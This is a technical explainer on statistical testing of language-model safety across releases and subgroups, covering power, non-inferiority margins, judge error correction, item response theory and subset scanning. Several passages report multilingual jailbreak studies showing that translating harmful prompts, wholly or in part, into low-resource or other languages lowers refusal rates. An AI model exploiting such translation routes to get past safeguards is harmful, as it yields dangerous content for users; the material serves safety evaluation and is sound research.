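*Power* is the chance that a test detects a drop of a given size. To detect a fall from 90% to 85% with 80% power, using the 5% threshold and no pairing, each version needs this many independent prompts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term is the sum of the variances of a single response under each version. A stricter threshold replaces 1.96 with a larger value, so the test needs more responses.

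| Groups tested | Bonferroni threshold | Prompts per group for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | about 680 |
| 10 | 0.005 | about 1,160 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | about 1,620 |

Testing a hundred groups would require about 162,000 prompts, or about 1,620 per group. MiJaBench has about 2,000 prompts per group in each language, which would be enough if the prompts were independent.

Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number needed. If the versions disagree on 10% of prompts, a single paired test needs about 310 instead of 680. Testing whether the subgroup dropped more than other groups takes more prompts, because the other groups' change is also uncertain. One comparison group of the same size roughly doubles the variance, while nine together increase it by only about a ninth.

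The number of prompts a test needs depends mostly on the size of the drop it must detect. Detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many prompts. Kaplan reports the smallest change that each of his tests could detect with 80% power. This was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and behaviour, for tests that used thirty questions in six wordings each. It was 11 to 23 points for tests that used 35 harmful requests in only one wording each.

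Most researchers use 80% power by convention, which means the test will miss one real drop in five. A developer who considers a missed drop worse than a false alarm could choose 95%. The smallest detectable change would then be 1.29 times as large, or the test would need about two thirds more prompts to detect the same change.

### Why "no significant drop" can mean little

With 100 prompts per version and no pairing, a test has only about a 19% chance of detecting a fall in refusal rate from 90% to 85%. Even if both versions refused 90 requests, the 95% interval for the change would run from −8 to +8 points. A report on a small group should therefore give the interval, to show how large a drop the test could have missed.

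The standard test is also easier to pass with weak evidence, because it assumes that there is no drop until the data show otherwise. The fewer prompts a developer uses for a group, the more likely the new version is to pass.

A *non-inferiority test*, which researchers use in drug trials, reverses this assumption. The developer first sets a margin, the largest fall that would be acceptable, such as 5 points. The test then assumes that the new version is worse by at least that margin, and the version passes only if the data rule this out. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval for the change must lie above −5 points. (A 90% interval leaves 5% on the side that matters.)

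In the ten-group example, the interval for each of the nine improved groups has a lower end of about −0.6 points, so version 2 passes for those groups. It clearly fails for the tenth. In the harder case, the lower end of the tenth group's interval is about −6.4 points, so version 2 fails again, even though the group's measured rate went up. The developer would then have to test more prompts, accept a wider margin or hold back the release.

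If the true rate stayed at 90%, a version would need about 445 prompts in a group to have an 80% chance of passing. Ten independent tests with 80% power would all pass only about 11% of the time, so an 80% chance of passing in all ten groups takes about 960 prompts per group.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a test with a margin, but for medical prediction tools rather than language models. The test assumes that performance has fallen by no more than the margin and raises an alarm only when there is evidence of a larger fall. When data are scarce, it therefore lets a tool stay in use, whereas a non-inferiority test would not approve it. This kind of alarm may suit a model already in service, where each false alarm disrupts users. Before a release, when the old version is still available,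 there is more reason to require evidence that the new version is not worse by more than the margin.

Kaplan provides the closest example for language models. When he finds no change, he reports how large a change in either direction the data still allow. A model whose training set was three-quarters harmful advice scored within 3 points of a comparison model trained only on correct advice when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points lower than the comparison model. Passing a non-inferiority test therefore supports a claim only about the settings the developer tested.

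The margin needs as much thought as the test. A margin of 5 points is modest for a group at 70%, but for a group at 99% it would allow harmful answers to rise from 1% to 6%. A margin in log-odds may therefore be better near the top of the scale. Small losses can also accumulate across releases. Given enough prompts, five releases that each lose 3 points from the one before could all pass with a 5-point margin, unless the developer also compares each one with a fixed older version.

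## Whether a test measures the same thing in every group

If a judge model or a translation is less accurate for one group than for the others, a test can show a gap or a drop that does not exist. Collecting more responses will not help, because the same error will affect them too. The problem is clearest when the groups are languages, since translation can change a prompt's meaning, the tested model can misinterpret the prompt, and the judge model can misclassify the answer.

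### How a judge's errors change a rate

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals. Its *specificity* is the share of all other responses that it labels correctly. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 97% in English and 85% in a second language, and mistakes 5% of other responses for refusals in both. If a model truly refuses 90% of harmful requests in each language, the measured rates are:

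- English: 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 87.8%
- Second language: 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 77.0%

The judge alone has produced a gap of almost 11 points. For a true refusal rate r, the general formula is:

measured rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity) = J × r + (1 − specificity)

Here J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels have nothing to do with the truth. Subtracting one version's measured rate from another's cancels the last term, which leaves:

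measured drop = J × true drop

If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, they can shrink a measured drop within a language but not create one. A true drop of 18 points would appear as 16.6 points in English, where J is 0.92, and 14.4 in the second language, where J is 0.80. Constant errors can still create a small drop in the second language relative to English. If refusals rose by 10 points in both languages, the measured gains would be 9.2 points in English and 8.0 in the second language, a relative drop of 1.2 points.

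A new refusal style breaks the assumption that the judge's error rates stay constant. Suppose version 2 still refuses 90% of requests in the second language, but words its refusals less directly, so the judge recognises only 70% of them. The measured rate falls from 77.0% to 63.5%, a false drop of 13.5 points. Refusal style also differs between languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe a joint test by government AI safety institutes in ten languages. They found that models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, which they attribute to politeness. A release that made a model's Korean more natural could therefore make the model appear less safe in Korean.

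### How well judges work in different languages

Studies rarely publish a judge's sensitivity and specificity for each language. Many instead report how often the judge agrees with people or with another judge, often using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies of multilingual judges and finds that several report only one figure for all languages combined, which can hide a judge's failure in one language.

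For *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers checked 320 of a judge's refusal labels in each of several Indian languages. Kappa was between 0.85 and 0.91 in every language except Telugu, where it was 0.56. The Telugu speakers disagreed with 68 labels, about one in five, and 46 of those came from four prompts. The native speakers marked the judge's labels as right or wrong instead of labelling the responses afresh, which may have raised agreement. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges usually matched human decisions about compliance and refusal more than 85% of the time, but did worse and varied more in Igbo.

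Judges tend to agree less about harmful compliance than about refusal, as they did in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit. In the pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, an experiment on partial translation, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had two judges label the same 2,376 Gemini responses. The judges disagreed about refusal on only 49 responses, in almost equal numbers each way. But replacing one judge with the other raised the measured rate of harmful compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%. Someone who changed judges between two model releases could mistake such an increase for a large drop in safety.

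High raw agreement can also mislead when one label is rare. For GPT-5.4-mini, Zhou and colleagues' judges agreed on 99.2% of harmful-compliance labels, but kappa was only 0.08. One judge found 5 harmful answers and the other found 19, with only one in common. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the same problem across languages. Its judges agreed mainly because they gave most responses the same label.

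### Item response theory

Even with a perfect judge, a low rate of safe responses in one language could come from the model, the language or a few faulty prompts. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, can help separate these causes. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty. Examiners can then fairly compare pupils who answered different questions.

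In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty:

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns log-odds into a probability. A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is 2 units higher has an 88% chance. A two-parameter version multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by the question's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates strong pupils from weak ones.

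A question shows *differential item functioning* if pupils of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly because they belong to different groups. A mathematics problem about cricket might be harder for pupils who have never seen the game. The comparison has to be between pupils of equal ability, because a lower average score in one group does not show that any particular question is unfair.

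Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, apply this theory to safety. Models take the place of pupils, prompts the place of questions, and languages the place of groups, while a safe response counts as a correct answer. For model j, prompt i and language L, their equation is:

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

- αᵢ is the prompt's discrimination.
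- θⱼ is the model's general robustness.
- δⱼL is how much safer or less safe the model is in language L than in English.
- βᵢ is how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English.
- γL is the extra difficulty of language L across all prompts.
- τᵢL is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, which is its differential item functioning.

For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose α is 1, θ is 1 and β is −1, so the model answers safely in English 88% of the time. In a language with γ = 0.5, the chance of a safe answer falls to 82%. If the model is also weaker in that language (δ = −0.5), the chance falls to 73%. A bad translation (τ = 1.5) would lower it further, to 38%, without any change in the model or the rest of the test.

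*The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge, uses the Rasch model and assumes that a question is equally hard in every translation. This assumption makes languages easy to compare, but any translation error then affects the estimate of the model's ability.

In Zhang and colleagues' equation, adding the same amount to γL and to every model's δⱼL leaves all predictions unchanged, so the equation alone cannot distinguish a harder language from models that are all less safe in it. This matters less when comparing two versions, because the shared amount cancels when one version's δ is subtracted from the other's. The difference would measure how much further safety fell in language L than in English. Zhang and colleagues did not use the equation to look for drops between versions, so this use is only a proposal.

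### What the model found in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts with translations into nine languages. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families at up to four randomness settings each, which gave 61 configurations. They collected ten responses to every prompt in each configuration, about 1.9 million in total. GPT-5.2 scored each response out of 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as safe.

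Earlier research suggested that results would be worst in *low-resource* languages, those with little training text. GPT models often fitted this pattern, giving the most harmful answers in Swahili or Javanese. But English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from Grok. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of English answers were harmful, compared with 12.3% of Bengali ones. Several configurations share the same underlying model, so it is fairer to count one per model. On that count, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models.

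The prompts may work best in English because people wrote them in English. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because English was also least safe for 22 of 53 configurations on a second test set, XSafety. However, XSafety also relies on translation, so this result does not fully rule out the explanation.

Prompt-specific gaps were most common in the languages with the least training text. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts had a τ larger than the language's overall effect, as did 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Some of the largest values came from faulty translations. For example, a question about how to hot-wire a car was mistranslated into Bengali as a harmless question about how to warm a car. The judge labelled only 43% of the answers safe, so the translation error made safety in Bengali look weak.

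Translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ, so bad translations seem to cause a few extreme values rather than the general pattern. Among 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values, native speakers thought 12 involved a concept or framing that didn't carry over, such as a US Social Security number.

Zhang and colleagues also report that large gaps cluster in physical topics, especially theft. That finding depends heavily on the hot-wiring question, which accounts for 8 of the 18 theft entries among the 100 largest gaps. Without it, theft's average τ falls from 4.0 to about 2.1, lower than in most other categories. A developer who relied on the category average might retrain a model on theft when it would be better to rewrite one question.

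The full model predicted held-out results well, even for a language absent from its training data. But a simple table of past rates for each prompt and language did slightly better for an unseen model family, which is the harder case for anyone hoping to predict a new release's weak points from older models.

### Tests in African languages

The largest reported gaps are in African languages. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 harmful requests in each of five languages. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

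The test could have produced much of this difference. Faruna detected refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot" and by counting very short replies as refusals, so a longer refusal in Yoruba would count as compliance. The English requests were also direct, while those in the other languages were framed as folklore, historical drama or traditional medicine, so the comparison changes both language and framing. With 14 prompts, a rate of 35% has a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 61%. Faruna defines the summary measure as the share of English refusals lost, but reports differences in percentage points. By the stated formula, Igala's loss would be 0.61, not 0.55.

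*AfriGuard* (2026) makes a closer comparison by translating prompts from ten African languages into English and testing both versions. Models refused few of the unsafe prompts in most of the African languages, and refused more of them in English. The size of the gap depended on the refusal detector. AfriGuard's own detector found more refusals in the African languages than a baseline did, possibly because the baseline cut off long inputs.

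Vij and colleagues had people check the labels and found smaller gaps between languages than Faruna did. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and used the human label wherever people and the judge disagreed. The rate of acceptable responses in each language, including Kiswahili, stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English rate. The models and prompts differed from Faruna's, so better labelling may not be the only reason the gaps were smaller. The exercise took place in February 2025, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), and newer models may behave differently.

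### Weak safety or weak comprehension

A model that misunderstands a harmful request may give an irrelevant reply, which lowers its refusal rate without causing harm. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) shows how much results can depend on how such replies are counted. Two judges labelled responses to MultiJail from Llama-3-8B-Instruct as safe, unsafe or invalid. In English, about 97% were safe and none were invalid. In Swahili, one judge found 88 safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid responses, and the other found 111, 133 and 71.

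| Treatment of invalid Swahili responses | Safe rate, GPT-4o as judge | Safe rate, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as unsafe | 28% | 35% |
| Leave them out | 41% | 45% |
| Count them as safe | 59% | 58% |

The choice also affects whether a test can detect a drop. Suppose a new version was better at Swahili and gave harmful responses in place of all 94 invalid ones. Harmful responses would rise from 41% to 72%, but the safe rate in the first row would stay at 28%. Reporting the three counts separately would reveal the change.

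Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer outside English only because it had not understood the prompts. A second model found signs of misunderstanding in 2.2% of the Javanese, Swahili and Bengali responses. After they removed these, English was still at least 6 points less safe than any of the three. But they had instructed the second model to classify every refusal of a harmful request as genuine. The audit could therefore detect visibly confused replies, but not a refusal triggered by one alarming word in a sentence Grok had otherwise misread.

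Harmless requests can also help check whether a model understands a language. Nawal and colleagues found that models fetched pages for harmless requests as readily in Igbo as in English, so a general failure to understand Igbo is less likely. Faruna relies on having written the prompts directly in each language, which avoids translation errors but does not show that the model understood the prompts.

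Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside models instead of at their answers. They worked with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and paired literal translations of harmful prompts with versions that native speakers had adapted to local culture. For each prompt, they recorded the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers it computes partway through processing. They then took three steps:

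1. Subtract the average hidden state for harmless English prompts from the average for harmful ones. The result is an English "refusal direction".
2. Calculate the same difference in the target language.
3. Measure how much of the English difference reappears in the target language. A value of 100% would mean that the full English signal was present.

The share was below 10% for every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%. In Mistral, the Swahili share was negative.

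Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understood the prompts but did not connect them to refusal, because the literal and adapted versions produced very similar directions (cosine similarity of 0.95 or more, where 1 is identical). This similarity is weak evidence of comprehension. Each pair shares a language and a topic, and both directions start from the same average for harmless prompts, so they could be similar even if the model understood little. The English signal would also be missing if the model had not understood the request. The study did not measure answers, so it does not show how often the models would have refused.

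### Translating one part of a prompt

Most multilingual tests translate the whole prompt, which makes it impossible to tell which part changed the response. In an October 2026 experiment, Zhou and colleagues split each harmful request in two. One part asks for something, such as "write a script", and the other gives the harmful content, such as "exploit vulnerabilities". They translated one part into Chinese or Spanish and left the other in English, so they could compare two versions of the same request that used the same two languages but differed in which part was translated.

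Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 5.3 percentage points more often when the asking part of a request was in Spanish than when the harmful part was, and the difference was the same for Chinese. DeepSeek showed the same difference in Spanish but almost none in Chinese (−0.5 points). None of these four results remained significant after Holm's correction. Mistral Small 4, which Zhou and colleagues added after seeing the first results, showed a difference of 13.7 points in Spanish (95% interval 8.4 to 18.9), which remained significant after the correction. Its harmful answers rose from 11.6% to 22.6% when the harmful part was the one in Spanish. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97% of requests in every arrangement, which left little room for a difference.

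Zhou and colleagues checked comprehension by separately asking Gemini to state what each mixed prompt was requesting. Gemini identified both parts in 70.4% of cases. Among requests where it understood both versions being compared, the difference was 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the difference. The amount of translated text might explain it, because the harmful part is usually longer. The results cover only 190 of the 300 sampled requests, and automatic checks removed every request about copyright.

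Vij and colleagues warn that translated prompts can mix languages when English names are left in them. If a developer's Spanish test set keeps technical terms in English and a later set translates them, the refusal rate could change by several percentage points even though the model is the same.

### Remedies and their costs

Comparing the judge's labels with human labels in each language shows how accurate the judge is in that language, but a useful estimate requires many human labels. Zhang and colleagues had people check 30 responses per language. Kappa between people and the judge was 1.00 in Swahili and 0.73 in Bengali, but even a judge that labels all 30 responses correctly could still have an error rate of about 10%. For most of the languages, including Swahili, the evaluators read the responses through Google Translate. Native speakers would be better, though Vij and colleagues had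 few reviewers for most languages and found that reviewers sometimes changed their minds about the same response.

With enough human labels, a developer can correct the measured rate by reversing the earlier formula:

corrected rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ J

For the second language in the example, this gives (0.77 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.80 = 90%, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. It also gives a way to choose which responses to label so that the interval is narrower.

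The correction makes the estimate less precise because it increases the variance in proportion to 1/J². If people label 50 true refusals and the judge recognises 85% of them, the uncertainty in that 85% alone gives the corrected rate a margin of error of about ±11 points. With 500 labelled refusals, the margin falls to about ±3.5 points. Testing two versions in ten languages would require 20 sets of that size, or 10,000 labelled refusals.

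Reusing one version's error rates for the other would halve the work, but it can make the comparison worse. In the example of the new refusal style, correcting both versions with version 1's sensitivity gives 90% and 73%, which increases the false drop from 13.5 points to 17. In tests of knowledge, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that one judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Sharing error rates between models in this subject could give a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting any correction. He also tested PPI++, a method that starts from the human-labelled sample and uses the judge's other labels to reduce noise. It was more stable with weak judges, but it needs human labels for every model.

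Using several judges costs less than hiring native speakers. It works best when the judges come from companies whose models are not under test, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. If the judges disagree much more about one language than about the others, a developer knows to spend money on human labels for that language. Agreement is less informative, because judges can make the same mistakes. In an audit of 185 responses, people agreed well with both of Zhou and colleagues' judges on refusal (kappa of 0.92 and 0.95) but less well on harmful compliance (0.78 and 0.76). Most of the errors on harmful compliance were false alarms.

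*Anchor items* are prompts that work the same way in every language, so they can be used to put the other prompts on a common scale. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 prompts whose results differed least between English and the other languages, and assumed that τ was close to zero for these. It is hard to know which prompts qualify before there is a scale to judge them by. In simulations resembling their data, between 2.5% and 27% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable. When half of all prompts had become harder in the same direction, 60% were unsuitable, which is worse than choosing at random.

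Anchors also cannot correct an error that affects every prompt in a language. If a judge misses 15% of Bengali refusals, including on the anchors, the loss will appear in the statistical model as Bengali's difficulty or as weaker safety in Bengali. Detecting that error still requires someone who reads Bengali.

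## Searching for a subgroup nobody named

The tests described so far start from a subgroup that someone has already listed, so they can miss a drop that affects a combination of features nobody thought to check. In the biography tests by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus refused far more often only when a user had both little education and foreign origin. A developer can easily check combinations of two traits by hand, but with five or ten labelled features they need an automatic search and a way to tell whether the result for the worst subgroup it finds is due to chance.

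### Too many combinations to list

Suppose a developer labels every test prompt with five features, such as language, topic and the group the prompt concerns, each with four possible values. To define a subgroup, the developer either picks one value for a feature or allows all four. That gives five options per feature and 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, including the whole test set.

A drop might also affect several values of one feature, such as both Hausa and Igbo. A subgroup can then include any non-empty set of a feature's four values, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 options per feature. Five features give 15⁵ = 759,375 subgroups, and ten give about 577 billion. Even if a computer could score them all, a Bonferroni correction for 759,375 tests would set the significance threshold at about 0.00000007. That is stricter than necessary, because most of these subgroups share many prompts.

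### Expected and observed outcomes

A *subset scan* searches for the subgroup whose results differ most from what was expected. Epidemiologists have used such scans to spot emerging outbreaks. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2017) adapted the method to find groups of people for whom a risk prediction is too high or too low. This version needs each case's features, expected probability and observed yes-or-no outcome.

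To compare two model versions, the outcome could be whether version 2 gives harmful content in answer to a harmful prompt. The expected probability determines which of the findings defined earlier the scan can return:

- **Gap:** every prompt gets version 2's overall rate. Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues (2022), in *Model-free feature selection to facilitate automatic discovery of divergent subgroups*, use an overall average in this way for medical and insurance data.
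- **Drop:** each prompt gets version 1's rate for prompts with the same features, which the developer can estimate with a regression.
- **Relative drop:** each prompt gets version 1's rate, adjusted for the overall change in odds between the versions.

If version 2 is worse everywhere, a scan for a drop may return almost the whole test set, and only a scan for a relative drop will find the subgroup with the largest drop.

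### Scoring one subgroup

The score compares two explanations of a subgroup's results. The first is that the expected probabilities are right. The second is that the odds of a harmful answer are q times as high as expected for every prompt in the subgroup. If prompt i has an expected probability pᵢ, the second explanation changes it to qpᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ + qpᵢ). Let yᵢ be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then:

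score = log q × Σyᵢ − Σ log(1 − pᵢ + qpᵢ)

The scan uses whichever q makes this largest. To find increases in harmful answers, it considers only values above 1.

Suppose version 1 leads us to expect harmful answers to 10% of a subgroup's 200 prompts, and version 2 gives 40. The score is the maximum of:

40 log q − 200 log(0.9 + 0.1q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = (40/160) ÷ (0.1/0.9) = 2.25, and the score is 32.4 − 23.6, or about 8.9. The results are therefore about 7,000 times as likely if the odds have risen by a factor of 2.25 as they are if nothing has changed.

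The multiplier q applies to the odds, not the rate. Here the rate doubled from 10% to 20%, while the odds rose by a factor of 2.25, from 1:9 to 1:4. The same q would raise a rate of 60% to 77%.

The score also depends on the subgroup's size. If version 2 gave 8 harmful answers to 20 prompts, the rate would have quadrupled, but the score would be only 6.2. A scan therefore tends to rank a large group with a moderate drop above a small one with a severe drop.

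### How the search stays fast

For any fixed q, the score is a sum over prompts, so each value of a feature raises or lowers it independently of the others. The best set of values contains all those that raise the score. As q rises, values drop out of this set in a fixed order, so a search over one feature only has to sort the values and score the first, the first two, the first three and so on. When all prompts have the same expected rate, the values are sorted by observed rate.

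In this invented example, each of four languages has 100 prompts and an expected harmful-answer rate of 10%. Version 2 gives 22 harmful answers in Hausa, 18 in Igbo, 11 in French and 6 in English.

| Languages included | Harmful answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 22 of 100 | 6.2 |
| Hausa and Igbo | 40 of 200 | 8.9 |
| Hausa, Igbo and French | 51 of 300 | 6.9 |
| All four | 57 of 400 | 3.6 |

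The scan needs four calculations to find the best of 15 possible sets. With 20 languages, it would need 20 instead of more than a million. It can also combine weak signals that separate tests might miss, such as Igbo's, which would score only 2.9 on its own.

The full algorithm repeats this step for each feature:

1. Start with a random subgroup.
2. Choose a feature and readmit all its values, keeping the restrictions on the other features.
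3. Sort the feature's values, score the sets in order and keep the best.
4. Do the same for the remaining features, and go through them all again until the score stops rising.
5. Start again from other random subgroups and keep the highest score found.

The third step always finds the best set for one feature, given the others. The whole search may still stop too early, at a subgroup that only changing two features at once would improve. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021), which scans for computer-generated images, uses random restarts for this reason.

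### Whether the best score could be chance

For one subgroup named in advance, the probability of getting 40 or more harmful answers out of 200 by chance is about 1 in 60,000. But if each of 759,375 subgroups had that probability of scoring 8.9, about a dozen would do so on average even if the model had not changed. These false signals would occur in clusters because the subgroups overlap, so no simple formula gives the probability of seeing at least one.

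Zhang and Neill instead draw a random outcome for every case from its expected probability, run the entire scan on the simulated data and record the highest score. They repeat this many times and compare the real score with the highest scores from the simulations. If 20 of 999 simulations reached at least the real score, the p-value would be (20 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) = 0.021. Comparing the real score of 8.9 with only the same subgroup's simulated scores would be a mistake, because the scan chose that subgroup for its high score.

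This method treats the expected probabilities as exact, but version 1's rates are estimates. If version 1 gave 20 harmful answers to the subgroup's 200 prompts, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 6.6% to 14.9%. Using the top of that interval as the expected rate would lower the score from 8.9 to 1.9.

A developer could account for this by shuffling the data instead. For each request, the developer would toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two versions' responses, swapping all rewordings of the request together. The developer would then recalculate the expected rates and repeat the scan. If the versions behave alike, swapping their responses doesn't change the distribution of scores, so the highest scores from the shuffled data show how high a score can get by chance. This paired shuffle is a proposal for comparing model versions and isn't part of Zhang and Neill's method.

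### How well the scan worked on other data

Zhang and Neill tested the scan on simulated data with four features of six values each, after altering the odds for 100 cases. When the altered cases were spread over several related combinations of features, the scan detected the change about 60% of the time, compared with about 25% for the lasso, a regression method that selects the most useful combinations. The lasso did better when the cases all belonged to a single combination of two or three features. A regression may therefore be better for detecting a drop confined to one narrow combination.

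Zhang and Neill also scanned predictions from COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,172 people. The scan found no significant error along racial lines, although much public debate had concerned the system's treatment of Black defendants. It first found that the system underestimated the risk for people with more than five prior offences. After they adjusted for prior offences, the scan picked out men under 25, 60% of whom reoffended, compared with a predicted 50%.

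### Why the result needs fresh prompts

The search will usually exaggerate even a real drop, as Kaplan's first test probably did. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time in each of 100 separate groups of 200 prompts. The worst group will typically show a rate of about 15% or 16% by chance. When the scan compares versions, chance can distort both versions' results, because the scan favours groups where version 2 happened to do unusually badly and version 1 unusually well. A developer should therefore test both versions on the fresh prompts.

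When Zhang and Neill tested the groups they had found in one half of each dataset on the other half, the errors were in the same direction but smaller. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, saw the same for the strongest pattern in their audit of Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave the model 160 questions that required it to look up codes in linked tables, and searched half of the questions for patterns. In that half, questions that needed a long chain of lookups had an error rate 67 percentage points higher than the others, compared with 48 points in the second half. Three of the six patterns they confirmed were larger in the second half, which can easily happen by chance with 80 questions in each half.

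Epidemiologists often have to reserve part of their data for confirmation, but a language model developer can write more prompts. These must be new requests that fit the subgroup's description, not rewordings of the ones that produced the finding. Because the description is now fixed, the ordinary test for a single named subgroup applies. If the true rate of harmful answers is 15% rather than 20%, the earlier calculation gives about 680 prompts per version.

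### Testing a list of candidates

A developer with a manageable list of candidate subgroups can test each one and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg method, introduced earlier. This method limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the reported drops. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten candidates and a limit of 5%, it compares the smallest with 0.005, the second with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on. It then reports every candidate up to the last one whose p-value falls below its threshold.

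If the three smallest p-values were 0.001, 0.008 and 0.012 and the others were all above 0.05, the method would report three subgroups, while Bonferroni would report only the first.

Repantis and colleagues compared several such rules on the same 160 questions, always requiring a difference of at least 10 points in the second half:

| Rule for choosing patterns in the first half | Patterns confirmed |
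|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg, limit of 5% | 2 |
| Largest difference in shuffled data | 3 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, limit of 10% | 6 |
| JANUS, their own method | 6 |

Like the scan's test, the second rule compares each pattern with the largest difference found anywhere after the errors are shuffled. Five of the six patterns involved long chains of lookups, so six findings can describe little more than one problem.

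JANUS estimates chance differences by shuffling the labels of each feature separately. When the data contained no real patterns, it still reported at least one confirmed pattern in up to 8.5% of simulated audits, compared with at most 1.6% for Benjamini-Hochberg at the 10% limit. Benjamini-Hochberg, the established method, found just as much with fewer false alarms.

No rule found a confirmed pattern in samples from two public question-answering benchmarks, but those samples were small. In simulations with samples of the same sizes, JANUS confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. A true difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it in 80% of simulations.

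### Clustering without labelled features

An analyst can also form groups without labels by using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar texts or images get similar numbers. A clustering method groups the data by embedding, and the analyst compares failure rates between the groups.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried this on a system that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They fitted the clusters on about 22,000 images, assigned another 22,000 to the same clusters, and measured performance only on the second set. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 clusters, but only from about 80% to 95% across groups defined by recorded information such as sex, age and the angle of the X-ray.

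Some of that wider range comes from the method. Bissoto and colleagues clustered the images partly by the system's own predictions, and the cluster with 61% accuracy consisted mainly of images the system classified as diseased. Such a cluster will contain most of the system's false alarms, whatever the patients have in common. Clustering model responses could mislead a developer in the same way, by producing a group of "prompts that version 2 answered". A developer can avoid this by clustering the prompts alone and using the same clusters for both versions.

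Many images in the second-worst cluster showed pacemakers, which the standard records did not list. After the researchers retrained the system to do better on that cluster, its balanced accuracy on a small set of pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the system's accuracy on diseased cases and its accuracy on healthy cases.

The clusters also depend on the embedding. With a general image model, none of the 15 clusters was linked to lung disease, but four were with a medical one. For prompts, one embedding might group requests by topic and another by language, so a drop that stands out in one set of clusters could be diluted in the other.

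### Searches that compare two models

Subset scanning comes from other fields, and no published study appears to have applied it to refusals across versions of a language model. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) applies it to language models' internal activations rather than their refusals.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) come closest to a search between versions in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They cluster prompts by meaning and send them to a model before and after a change. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from each cluster and proposes a description of how the two versions differ. A second language model then uses that description to guess which version wrote each answer to other prompts in the cluster. The description counts as validated if the guesses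 are more accurate than chance after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

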